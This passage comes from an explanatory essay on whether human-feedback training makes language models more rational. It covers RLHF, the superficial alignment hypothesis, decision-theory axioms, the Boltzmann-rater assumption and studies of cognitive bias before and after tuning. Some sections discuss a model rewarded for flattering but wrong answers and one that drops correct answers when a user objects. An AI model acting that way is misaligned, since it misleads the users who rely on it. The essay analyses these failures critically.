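- The system learns from more than one dataset, at least one of which records human intuition.
- The human data directly affects the model's parameters.
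- A constraint limits how far the human data can move the model.

RLHF meets all of these conditions. Pretraining text and raters' comparisons supply the datasets, reinforcement learning changes the parameters, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model is the constraint. Saghafian and Idan contrast this merger of human and machine with human-in-the-loop designs, which they compare to a business partnership. In most of those designs, a person labels data, prepares training data or handles difficult cases, but the person's judgement does not become part of the model.

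The evidence that intuition can improve a stronger algorithm comes from medicine. Saghafian's laboratory studied transplant patients with the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. The researchers trained one model to imitate physicians' guesses about whether a patient would be back in hospital within 30 days, then fed its output into a second model together with the usual patient data. The combined system predicted better than either the best algorithm or the best physicians, even though the physicians alone predicted much less accurately than the algorithm. The physicians' guesses must have contained information that the second model had not extracted from the patient data.

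This is good evidence that a weaker judge can improve a stronger one, but the case differs importantly from RLHF. The researchers could use hospital records of which patients came back to check whether intuition had made the predictions more accurate. Chatbots are usually judged by whether people like their answers, and a model trained on people's preferences will probably do well on that test whether or not it has become more accurate. Saghafian and Idan list better results on such measures, including how helpful users find a chatbot, among the advantages of centaurs.

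Drawing on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, among others, they also describe intuition as unconscious pattern recognition that is reliable only after long experience in a stable environment with dependable feedback. Raters have a lifetime of such experience in judging whether a reply is clear or polite, but not in judging claims about drug interactions when they never learn whether the claims were true. Saghafian and Idan answer that symbiotic learning gives both sides feedback and limits the influence of intuition. The limit keeps the model from drifting too far, but it applies equally to sound and mistaken judgements.

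OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, is an awkward case for the thesis. Saghafian and Idan do not count it as a full centaur because, on their account, it learned from reasoning that people had written out, which is conscious rather than intuitive. They acknowledge that o1 greatly outperformed GPT-4, which they do count as a centaur, in mathematics and coding, but add that it did no better, and sometimes worse, on ambiguous tasks and those that require knowledge gained through experience. If that division is right, human intuition contributed most where the goal was vague and did not drive progress on problems with definite answers.

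In *ChatGPT and Other Language AIs Are Nothing without Humans*, a Scientific American essay first published by The Conversation, John Nelson argued that models depend on people in a different way. He gave the example of a language model trained on seven sentences about bears. Four give different facts, such as that bears have claws, and the other three all read "Bears are secretly robots." The model would be most inclined to produce the robot sentence because it is the most frequent. Real training text contains conflicting claims about almost everything, and Nelson argued that models learn which to prefer from users, developers and hired contractors.

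He also described who those contractors are. Journalists at Time magazine had found that hundreds of workers in Kenya spent thousands of hours reading and labelling racist, sexist and violent text so that ChatGPT would not copy it. They earned no more than two dollars an hour, and many reported psychological distress. This part of the argument is about what developers owe these workers, and it applies whether or not another method could have done the same work.

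Nelson's evidence that a model "needs feedback, not just content" is weaker. When he asked ChatGPT to summarise several plots, it made only a few mistakes with *The Lord of the Rings* but muddled the characters and places in *The Pirates of Penzance* and *The Left Hand of Darkness*, although good summaries of all three were available online. He inferred that the model lacked feedback on the two lesser-known works. But a very famous novel also appears far more often in the pretraining text, which would produce the same pattern without feedback. InstructGPT could also follow instructions in French with hardly any French in its training data, which suggests that a model can handle subjects its raters have not covered.

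Nelson's broader claim of dependence covers the people who wrote the text that models learn from, the engineers who built and ran the systems, and the raters who judged the answers. A base model depends just as heavily on the writers and engineers, so their contribution does not show that feedback is indispensable. His prediction that models will always need human workers to keep improving does concern feedback, and a later section covers the directly relevant evidence on training without raters.

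The New York Times gave a simpler example with two chatbots from November 2022. Meta's Galactica went offline within days, while OpenAI's ChatGPT became a sensation, and the newspaper credited human feedback for the difference. But the two systems also had different base models and purposes. The host of SuperDataScience's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM*, a podcast interview with Thomas Scialom of Meta, described Galactica as a model specifically for science. ChatGPT was for general conversation, and it had learned partly from dialogues that its trainers wrote. People also tend to hold a scientific tool to a stricter standard of accuracy. The contrast therefore illustrates the claim well but is weak evidence for it. The comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3 is much stronger evidence because the two had the same architecture and differed only in the fine-tuning.

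### Feedback as a way to bring out existing abilities

The InstructGPT results may instead mean that the abilities were in GPT-3 from the start and that feedback only made the model use them when asked. Several facts support this reading. An example prompt improved GPT-3's answers without any training. The raters' demonstrations amounted to about five novels' worth of text, almost all in English, which is far too little to teach a model French or programming. The 1.3-billion-parameter model almost certainly contained less knowledge than the version of GPT-3 it beat. Scores on standard tests fell, but they should have risen if feedback had been a source of general ability.

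*LIMA* (2023) called this reading the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which style of answer to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for that later training. The researchers trained a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, using imitation alone, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. Some examples came from question-and-answer forums, and people wrote others by hand. The prompts covered many subjects, but all the answers had the style of a helpful assistant.

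*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested how much such a model can do. It trained one copy of a base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. It then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare the two copies' answers to new mathematics problems. The copy trained on LIMA's examples won more of the comparisons, even though many of its answers were wrong.

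That result weakens the superficial alignment hypothesis, because a helpful style did not make the model reliable at mathematics. It also weakens preference tests as evidence about ability, since a fluent wrong answer could beat a correct one. The judge was a model, so people might have chosen differently. But the InstructGPT win rates are also preference results, so the same caution applies to them as evidence about ability.

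For several years, supporters and critics of the hypothesis disagreed partly because nobody had defined it precisely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposed a measurable definition, in which a task's complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance on it. If the program uses a pretrained model, only the additional instructions and data count towards its length. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model makes the shortest program for many difficult tasks drastically shorter.

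The researchers estimated these lengths for mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, with three models. In some cases, a program of a few kilobytes, about a page or two of text, was enough to get strong performance from a pretrained model. They also compared saved copies of models from different stages of training. After pretraining alone, strong performance was often possible but required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. A megabyte is about as much text as a long novel, and a gigabyte is a thousand times more. After the later training stages, less than a kilobyte was enough.

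On this measure both readings are partly right. Pretraining makes strong performance possible, which supports the view that feedback mainly draws out existing abilities. But an ability that requires a large amount of extra data to use helps little when someone types a one-line question. Later training makes that ability usable, which is a substantial contribution even if it adds little knowledge. The measurements cover all training after pretraining, which may include more than human feedback, so they do not show how much of the change was due to raters. GPT-4's exam results before and after RLHF, discussed in the section on experiments with rationality, are a more direct test of whether raters add ability.

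### Necessity and cost

The LIMA experiment is evidence against calling human feedback a "core ingredient" if that means a useful chatbot cannot exist without raters' comparisons. The model learned to act as an assistant without any. But people wrote or selected its 1,000 examples, and the researchers decided what a helpful assistant should sound like. Prompted GPT-3 also depended on people who knew what a good reply looked like. These cases show that a model can work with much less human judgement than InstructGPT used, and in a different form, but they do not settle whether it can work with none.

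The case that human feedback is a cheap and effective ingredient is much stronger. OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing to pretrain the largest GPT-3, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second sustained for a day. Training it on demonstrations took 4.9 and the reinforcement step took 60, so the two tuning stages together needed less than 2% of the computing used for pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the total cost of tuning, including data collection and experimental runs, was also a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

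Since raters preferred the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to a GPT-3 over 100 times larger, the researchers concluded that tuning existing models was a better use of resources than training bigger ones. They limited this conclusion to their own customers' language tasks, and it concerns what raters preferred. It also assumes the base model has already been trained. The 65 units of compute used for tuning produced a large gain because 3,640 units had already gone into pretraining.

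## What it means for a model or a rater to be rational

People who say human feedback makes a model more rational mean more than that raters like its answers. Whether they are right depends on how they define "rational".

In its loosest sense, "rational" means sensible and on topic. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similarly broad definition of rationality as being guided by reasons, or being reasonable. Human feedback clearly improved GPT-3 in this sense, since InstructGPT, the version trained with that feedback, answers requests that GPT-3 would often just continue. But a sensible-sounding answer can be false, and a model can stay on topic while contradicting itself from one reply to the next.

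Stricter definitions can also conflict. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Zhou and colleagues count betrayal as rational in that case, but they give higher marks for cooperation when groups of models play the game repeatedly. Each rule suits its game, but a model that always betrays would score well on the first test and badly on the second.

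### Coherent choices

Economists usually apply the word to patterns of choice. They ask whether an agent's choices fit together, whatever the agent happens to want. The standard account is expected utility theory. Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility when its preferences satisfy four axioms, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*:

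- Completeness: the agent can rank any two options.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: preferences change smoothly as probabilities change.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when both come with the same fixed chance of getting C instead.

People often break the last of these. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a classic case. Offered a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000, people tend to take the first. Offered an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000, they tend to take the certain money, a pattern psychologists call the certainty effect. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but no utilities fit both. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the first choice implies that 0.20 × u($4,000) is greater than 0.25 × u($3,000). Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8 × u($4,000)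 greater than u($3,000), but the second choice implies the reverse.

Itzhak and colleagues count the option with the higher average payout as the rational one each time. Under expected utility theory, someone who takes the $3,000 option in both cases can also be rational, because they may get little benefit from the extra $1,000.

The usual argument for coherence is that incoherent agents lose money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for any swap to an option it prefers. It starts with A, pays to swap A for C, pays to swap C for B, and pays to swap B for A, so it ends up back with A and three dollars poorer. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

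Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that the argument supports all four axioms. Someone may be unable to rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has argued that a money pump can exploit such a person too. They might give up the Paris job for the one in Rome, then give that up for the Paris job at slightly lower pay. Another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, replied that they can avoid the loss by refusing any offer worse than one they have already turned down. If he is right, it is not irrational for a chatbot to decline to rank two careers for a user.

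A coherent agent also ignores irrelevant options. Itzhak and colleagues give the example of two phones, one at $130 with a quality rating of 40 and one at $350 with a rating of 60. If the shop adds a phone at $400 with a rating of 50, nobody should buy it, because the $350 phone is cheaper and better. But the new phone makes the $350 one look like a good deal, and some buyers who would have taken the $130 phone now switch. Either of the original phones was a reasonable choice, so their mistake is switching because of an irrelevant option. This is the decoy effect, and the experimental design goes back to Huber and colleagues in 1982.

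A single comparison of two answers can't include a decoy. But InstructGPT's raters ranked several answers at once, so a poor answer in the batch could have affected how they ordered the others.

Researchers can test coherence without an answer key. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave language models choices designed to test the four axioms and counted how often the models followed them. Models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing followed the axioms more often.

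But a coherent agent can want or believe anything. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, even an agent that does nothing fits some utility function, such as one that values doing nothing most. A medical chatbot that always ranked herbal remedies above antibiotics would give patients bad advice, but it could pass every test in this section so far. Its rankings would contain no cycles, and adding decoys would not change them.

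Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, separate two ways such a system can fail. It can have the wrong goal, or it can fail to produce the answers that best serve the goal it has. They call only the second failure irrational, so by their definition the herbal chatbot may be rational. Under this definition, a model's rationality depends heavily on who sets the goal. On one set of conversations, Qian and He scored answers from 0 to 1 by whether a judge preferred them to a reference answer, and used a stronger model's average score as the rational standard. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, fell short of that standard by 0.03 when it judged the answers itself and by 0.21 when another model judged them.

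### Sound reasoning

A person who reasons soundly draws conclusions that the evidence supports. This includes making valid inferences, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Itzhak and colleagues give an example of an invalid inference: all diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, because the premises would still hold if all transparent gems were sapphires. People tend to accept such arguments when they already believe the conclusion, which is called belief bias. They do better when made-up words replace "diamonds" and "gems".

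Reasoning about probability has rules too. In psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's Linda problem, people read about a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student, then decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% choose the feminist bank teller, according to *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so if five in a hundred women who fit the description are bank tellers, at most five can be feminist bank tellers.

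As that article's title suggests, some researchers doubt that this is a failure of reasoning. People may take "bank teller" to mean a teller who is not a feminist, or "probable" to mean plausible. Tversky and Kahneman changed the first option to a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57% still got it wrong. When other researchers asked how many of 100 such women would fit each description, the error rate fell to about 20%. Wording explains much of the effect but not all of it.

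Nobody knows the true probability that Linda is a bank teller, so the mistake is in how two estimates relate to each other. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of probability judgements, therefore treats it as a failure of coherence. Sound reasoning requires beliefs to be coherent with each other and to fit the world.

One way to test that fit is to measure calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. Zhou and colleagues measure overconfidence this way. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge, though. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help people tell which days will be wet.

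A harder case is a model that answers accurately but changes its answer when a user objects. A test that scores only first answers will miss this. Whether the change is irrational depends on how much the objection reveals. Suppose the model's first answers to questions of some kind are right 95% of the time, and users object to 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. After an objection, the chance that the model was right is

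(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6) = 86%

The model should be less sure but keep its answer. If its first answers were right only 55% of the time, the same calculation gives 29%, and it should reconsider. A model that changes its answer after every objection, regardless of its record, reasons badly even if its first answers are excellent.

### The Boltzmann-rational rater

In reward learning, rationality is a property of the rater, and developers express it as a single number, β. The usual assumption is a Boltzmann-rational rater, whose probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × quality). Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe β as a coefficient that models how rational the person is. For two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with β multiplying the gap in quality, and the rater picks the better answer this often:

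| | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 51% | 55% | 73% |
| β = 1 | 55% | 73% | 99% |
| β = 5 | 73% | 99% | over 99.99% |

At β = 0 the rater is tossing a coin. As β grows, the rater comes closer to always picking the better answer.

The 73% appears three times in the table, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure β. If 73 of 100 raters pick answer A, they may be careless people looking at a large difference in quality or careful people looking at a small one. Their choices determine only the product of β and the quality gap, and that product is about 1 here. They don't even determine the sign of β, because raters who favoured the worse answer, with β at −1, would produce the same 73% if A were worse by 1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out such possibilities.

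Developers therefore assume a value for β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observed in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. To estimate β, they needed tasks whose true reward they already knew. In their simulations, an agent moved around a grid of coloured squares with known values, a simulated person gave feedback based on those values, and they fitted β to the feedback. Nobody has a comparable list of values for replies to a grieving user. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), this kind of calibration is not feasible for most tasks.

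Comparisons can reveal differences in β between raters who share the same tastes. If one rater picks the better of two answers 73% of the time and another picks it 55% of the time, the first rater's β is about five times as high. The overall scale of β remains unknown.

The assumed value of β can affect the finished model. Changing β from 1 to 5 makes every fitted gap one-fifth as large. If the penalty strength λ is 0.2 and two answers start out equally likely, shrinking the gap between them from 1 to 0.2 cuts the ideal model's share of answer A from 99% to 73%. A developer can cancel the difference by also dividing λ by five, so in practice tuning λ may hide the effect of the chosen β.

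Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose one answer is better by 1 and a rater picks the other by mistake. If the developer assumes β is 0.2, that mistake has a 45% probability under the true scores, so it is very weak evidence against them. If the developer assumes β is 5, the probability falls to 0.7%, and a single mistake counts as strong evidence against the true scores.

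The formula has a deeper limitation. It allows only for random mistakes that become rarer as the gap between the answers widens, so with any positive β, the rater picks the better answer more than half the time. In the Linda problem, most people pick the worse one. If 85% of raters did the same, fitting the formula with β at 1 would give the wrong answer a lead of ln(85/15), or about 1.7 points. A different positive β would change the size of that lead, but the wrong answer would still score higher. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, address this by lowering β for individual choices that look biased, a method discussed in the section on raters' reliability.

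Boltzmann rationality cannot explain the decoy effect either. Suppose β is 1 and two phones have qualities of 1 and 0. A Boltzmann-rational buyer picks the better one 73% of the time. Adding a third phone with a quality of −2 changes the shares to about 71%, 26% and 4%, but the first phone is still 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the second. At any β, adding a third phone leaves the ratio between the first two unchanged, so it cannot shift buyers from one to the other. Lowering β therefore makes a rater more careless but does not add cognitive biases, which even careful raters can have.

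### What comparisons can reward

A rater can rationally choose an answer they know is wrong. Suppose a user shares a poem and asks whether it is good enough to publish. One answer correctly says it is not, and the other is warm and encouraging but wrong. A rater who knows this picks the encouraging answer because they think kindness matters more here. If they always choose this way, their choices are coherent, and their reasoning is sound because they hold no false belief about the poem. They may have a very high β in the Boltzmann formula, with "quality" standing for whatever they value. If their instructions put truth first, they have broken the instructions, but that does not make them irrational.

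Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences, which a bias can obscure in the choices they express. This assumption fits the Linda problem, where many people would presumably change their answer after someone explained the rule, but it fits the poem badly, because the rater already knows the facts. A developer could tell these two cases apart by explaining the facts and asking again. An ordinary comparison records the same click in both, and also when a rater picks the confident answer because checking the facts is too hard.

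Training on comparisons rewards the answers raters prefer, so a model becomes more coherent or reasons better only to the extent that raters prefer answers with those qualities. If 85% of raters prefer a valid argument, training favours valid arguments, but it favours the conjunction fallacy just as strongly if 85% choose the feminist bank teller in the Linda problem. With λ at 0.5 and both answers equally likely at the start, the ideal model would give the majority's answer 97% of the time in either case. Paid raters with instructions and time to think might do much better on the Linda problem than Tversky and Kahneman's participants did, and if most of them chose correctly, training would favour the correct answer.

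Coherence is especially hard to reward because raters compare answers to the same prompt. The decoy effect shows up only across two prompts, one with two phones and one with three. A rater who sees a model recommend the $350 phone in the second prompt has no reason to mark the answer down, since the recommendation is defensible. The rater will probably never see what the model recommended in the first. The reward model ranks the answers to any one prompt consistently, but that ranking doesn't require the model being trained to choose consistently across conversations.

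The same difficulty applies to calibration. A rater who reads "I am 70% sure" can judge whether the tone is suitably modest, but to find out whether the 70% is accurate, someone would have to collect many such answers and count how many were right.

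## Experiments on whether human feedback makes models more rational

The best evidence that human feedback makes models more rational comes from trick questions. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake. How long does it take to cover half the lake? The answer is 47 days, because the patch doubles on the last day, but many people say 24. The question comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to find out whether people check their first answer.

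Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave several language models this test along with semantic illusions, which are questions containing a false detail that readers tend to miss. A well-known example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. GPT-3 made the same intuitive mistakes as people, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 largely avoided them. In a version published later that year in *Nature Computational Science*, with Michal Kosinski as a third author, the researchers reported that these mistakes had become more common as the earlier models grew, and that the trend reversed with ChatGPT.

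OpenAI trained ChatGPT and GPT-4 on human feedback, so the feedback may have caused the improvement. Size is a less likely cause, because among the earlier models, the larger ones made more of these errors. Writing out their working before answering could also have helped the chat models, but they remained accurate when the published study prevented this. Other changes that OpenAI made between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, including changes to the training text, could still explain the improvement. GPT-4's training also included two collections of mathematics problems meant to improve its reasoning.

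Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark that combines many tests of rationality, and their results suggest that human feedback isn't enough on its own to make models rational. In case models had memorised famous questions, they changed the names and numbers in the Cognitive Reflection Test and in tests of two other errors, including the conjunction fallacy from the Linda problem. GPT-4o scored 88% on both the original and the altered questions. Meta had also tuned its smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, on human feedback, but that model scored 12% on the originals and 6% on the altered ones. Across the whole benchmark, larger models generally scored higher.

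### Cognitive biases before and after tuning

A fairer test compares a base model with tuned versions of the same model. Itzhak and colleagues did this in 2023, in a study that a journal published the following year, with the decoy effect, the certainty effect and belief bias. They asked each model two versions of every question. The treatment version contains the feature that misleads people, such as a decoy product, and the control version leaves it out. In each question one option is the target, which the bias should make more attractive. The score is

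bias = (share of treatment answers that pick the target) − (share of control answers that pick the target)

If a model picks the target in 90% of treatment questions and 70% of control questions, its score is 0.20. A score of 1 is the strongest possible bias in the human direction, 0 is no bias, and −1 is the strongest bias in the opposite direction.

For the certainty effect, the target is the option with the lower average payout, which becomes a sure thing in the treatment version. The decoy effect has two scores, because the decoy can make either the more expensive or the cheaper product look good. For belief bias, the target is the correct verdict on an argument. The control arguments use made-up words, while in the treatment arguments everyday knowledge points to the correct verdict, so valid arguments have believable conclusions and invalid ones have unbelievable conclusions. A high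 score means that the model judges arguments much better when it can rely on everyday knowledge.

| Model | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments | Decoy, dearer product | Decoy, cheaper product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base GPT-3) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| davinci-002 (instruction tuning) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| davinci-003 (instruction tuning and RLHF) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
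| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 (instruction tuning) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct (instruction tuning) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate example answers to requests. Every tuned model scored higher than its base model on certainty and belief, but the gaps between T5 and Flan-T5 on certainty and between davinci and davinci-002 on valid arguments were not statistically significant. Only the step from davinci-002 to davinci-003 adds RLHF. Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct learned from example answers alone, so they provide no evidence about raters' comparisons.

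The largest change in that step was in the certainty effect, which rose from 0.24 to 0.67. A coherent model would make the same choice in both versions of a question like the one about $4,000 and $3,000. Davinci-003 often switched, so by this measure it was much less coherent than davinci-002. But this comparison covers only one pair of models, and OpenAI did not publish everything it changed between them. Davinci-003's score also depended on the prompt, falling from 0.67 to 0.43 when the researchers put one unrelated example question before each test question.

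The base model's scores near zero are weaker evidence of rationality than they seem, because davinci picked the last option almost every time in the decoy test. The test used every possible order of the options, so a model that always picks the last one would pick the target in half of the two-option control questions and a third of the three-option treatment questions. Its decoy score would be 1/3 − 1/2, or about −0.17, close to the −0.15 and −0.17 in the table. In the certainty test, both versions have two options, so the same model would score exactly 0. A model that ignores the content of the options cannot show a human bias about them, so some of the increase after tuning may come from the model starting to respond to the content of the question.

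This objection applies much less to the comparison of davinci-002 with davinci-003, since both responded to the content of the questions. The researchers also had to measure choices in two ways, because base models often replied with more questions. They read the tuned models' choices from the text those models wrote, but estimated the base models' choices from the probabilities they gave to each possible answer.

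The decoy results are much less consistent than the others. Davinci-003 showed almost no effect for the more expensive product and a small one for the cheaper product. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 for the more expensive product because it already chose that product nearly every time in the control version, so a decoy could hardly make it more popular. When an even more expensive decoy appeared, Flan-T5 sometimes bought the decoy, although it was a worse deal. People who fall for a decoy don't usually buy it. GPT-4, tested with one example question, had the strongest decoy effect in that comparison, at 0.38 for the more expensive product.

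Belief-bias questions have correct answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as bias. Tuning made the GPT-3 models more accurate at judging arguments overall, but it also made them rely more on whether the conclusion was believable. Whether they became more rational therefore depends on which measure is used. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the GPT models, at 84%, and its belief-bias scores were slightly lower than davinci-003's when both had one example question. It was also less subject to the certainty effect, at 0.20 compared with 0.43. The researchers thought that GPT-4's mathematics training might have helped, but they could not separate its effect from those of the many other differences between the models.

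Zhou and colleagues also ran their benchmark on davinci-002 and davinci-003 to find out what RLHF added. They published the scores only as a chart and drew no conclusion about the effect. They suggested that fine-tuning helps in strategic games, because three models fine-tuned from Llama scored higher there than the 13-billion-parameter Llama. But they list the chat version of Llama, which Meta had already tuned on human feedback, so they were not comparing a model before and after tuning.

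Some of the benchmark's measures also depend on how a model describes itself, such as a questionnaire about how much the respondent likes to think analytically. Qwen-32b, an open model from Alibaba, scored a perfect 1.00 on this questionnaire, compared with a human average of 0.60, but it scored 0.33 on an abstract logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Raters may well reward an assistant for sounding thoughtful, so a high questionnaire score could reflect their preferences as easily as good reasoning.

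### Biases from pretraining

One result in the 2023 study suggested that the biases might predate the tuning. When the researchers gave the base Mistral model a few example questions to show it the format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed near zero.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated whether models' biases come from pretraining or from instruction data by swapping training data between two models. Developers had originally tuned OLMo, with 7 billion parameters, on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant, and T5, with 11 billion, on Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks. The researchers tuned each base model separately on both collections. The two models tuned on Flan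 should resemble each other if the biases came from the instruction data, while the two versions of OLMo should resemble each other if the biases came from pretraining.

These two models were a good choice because tuning had affected them differently:

| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
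| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

On two of the three measures, OLMo moved away from the human pattern after tuning. Instruction tuning therefore does not always increase human-like bias, although earlier results seemed to suggest that it did. But the tuned model's score of −0.32 is not more rational than a score of 0.04, because it means the model judged valid arguments worse when the conclusion was believable than when the argument used made-up words.

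The researchers measured 32 biases in every tuned model. Thirty came from a benchmark by Simon Malberg and colleagues, which tests each bias in 200 realistic scenarios. One scenario for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, asks a manager what share of a budget to allocate, and the treatment version first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. The researchers trained each combination of model and data three times with different random starting points, because chance alone can change a tuned model's biases. Some biases were close to zero in one run and much larger in another, but the averages over the three runs kept most of the original models' patterns.

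Each model's 32 scores form a profile, and the researchers measured the distances between profiles. With models grouped by base model, the average distance was 1.18 within groups and 1.33 between groups. With models grouped by instruction data, it was 1.24 within groups and 1.28 between groups. Sharing a base model therefore brought profiles closer together than sharing instruction data did. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned. The biases on which OLMo and T5 had moved in opposite directions mostly kept their direction after the swap.

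Itzhak and colleagues concluded that pretraining is the main source of the biases. The comparison supports that ranking, but most of the differences between profiles remain even between models with the same base. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here covers every difference between the two base models. Most importantly here, the experiment swapped instruction data and did not use raters' comparisons, so it does not show whether preference training would have changed the profiles more. The step from davinci-002 to davinci-003 suggests that it would have.

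### Exam scores and calibration

OpenAI, unlike outside researchers, had access to both the base version of GPT-4 and the version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the two on the multiple-choice parts of exams written for people. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining and that RLHF had not significantly changed it. The comparison left out free-response questions because the tuned model's skill at following instructions would have given it an advantage.

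This is strong evidence against the idea that raters taught GPT-4 to reason better, at least in the way that exams test. It also fits the view that feedback mainly draws out existing abilities. The result was different on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, where the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 but the tuned version was much better. Training can discourage a model from repeating popular myths, which makes its answers more accurate without necessarily adding knowledge.

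Calibration got worse after post-training. On multiple-choice questions about academic and professional subjects, the base model's confidence in its answers closely matched how often they were right, but the match was considerably weaker in the post-trained model. OpenAI did not establish the cause, and post-training included more than raters' comparisons, but the formula for the ideal model given earlier shows how reinforcement learning could damage calibration without changing exam scores.

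Suppose a base model gives 70% probability to its preferred answer on each of a large group of questions and is right on 70% of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the alternative, whether or not it is correct. With a penalty strength λ of 0.5, tuning raises the odds of the preferred answer from 70:30, or about 2.3, to 2.3 × e², or about 17, which is a probability of about 95%. The tuned model still prefers the same answers, so its exam score stays at 70%, but it is now overconfident by about 25 percentage points.

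In this example the damage comes from a reward that does not depend on whether the answer is right. A reward that favoured only correct answers would raise accuracy along with confidence, but raters can rarely provide one for hard questions. Other researchers cannot repeat OpenAI's comparison because OpenAI never released the base version of GPT-4.

### Preferences and beliefs

Economists divide rationality into preferences, which should be consistent, and beliefs, which should follow the evidence. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used this division to test twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked each model six classic questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, and collected 100 answers to each question. They classified each answer as rational, human-like if it made the mistake most people make, or neither.

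In one preference question, the model first has $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. Then it has $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both cases, the options are to end up with $1,500 for certain or to have an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount when the options are framed as gains and gamble when they are framed as losses, which is inconsistent if they care only about how much money they end up with.

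The table shows the number of questions on which each company's most advanced model in the study gave mostly human-like or mostly rational answers:

| Model | Preference questions, mostly human-like (of 6) | Belief questions, mostly rational (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

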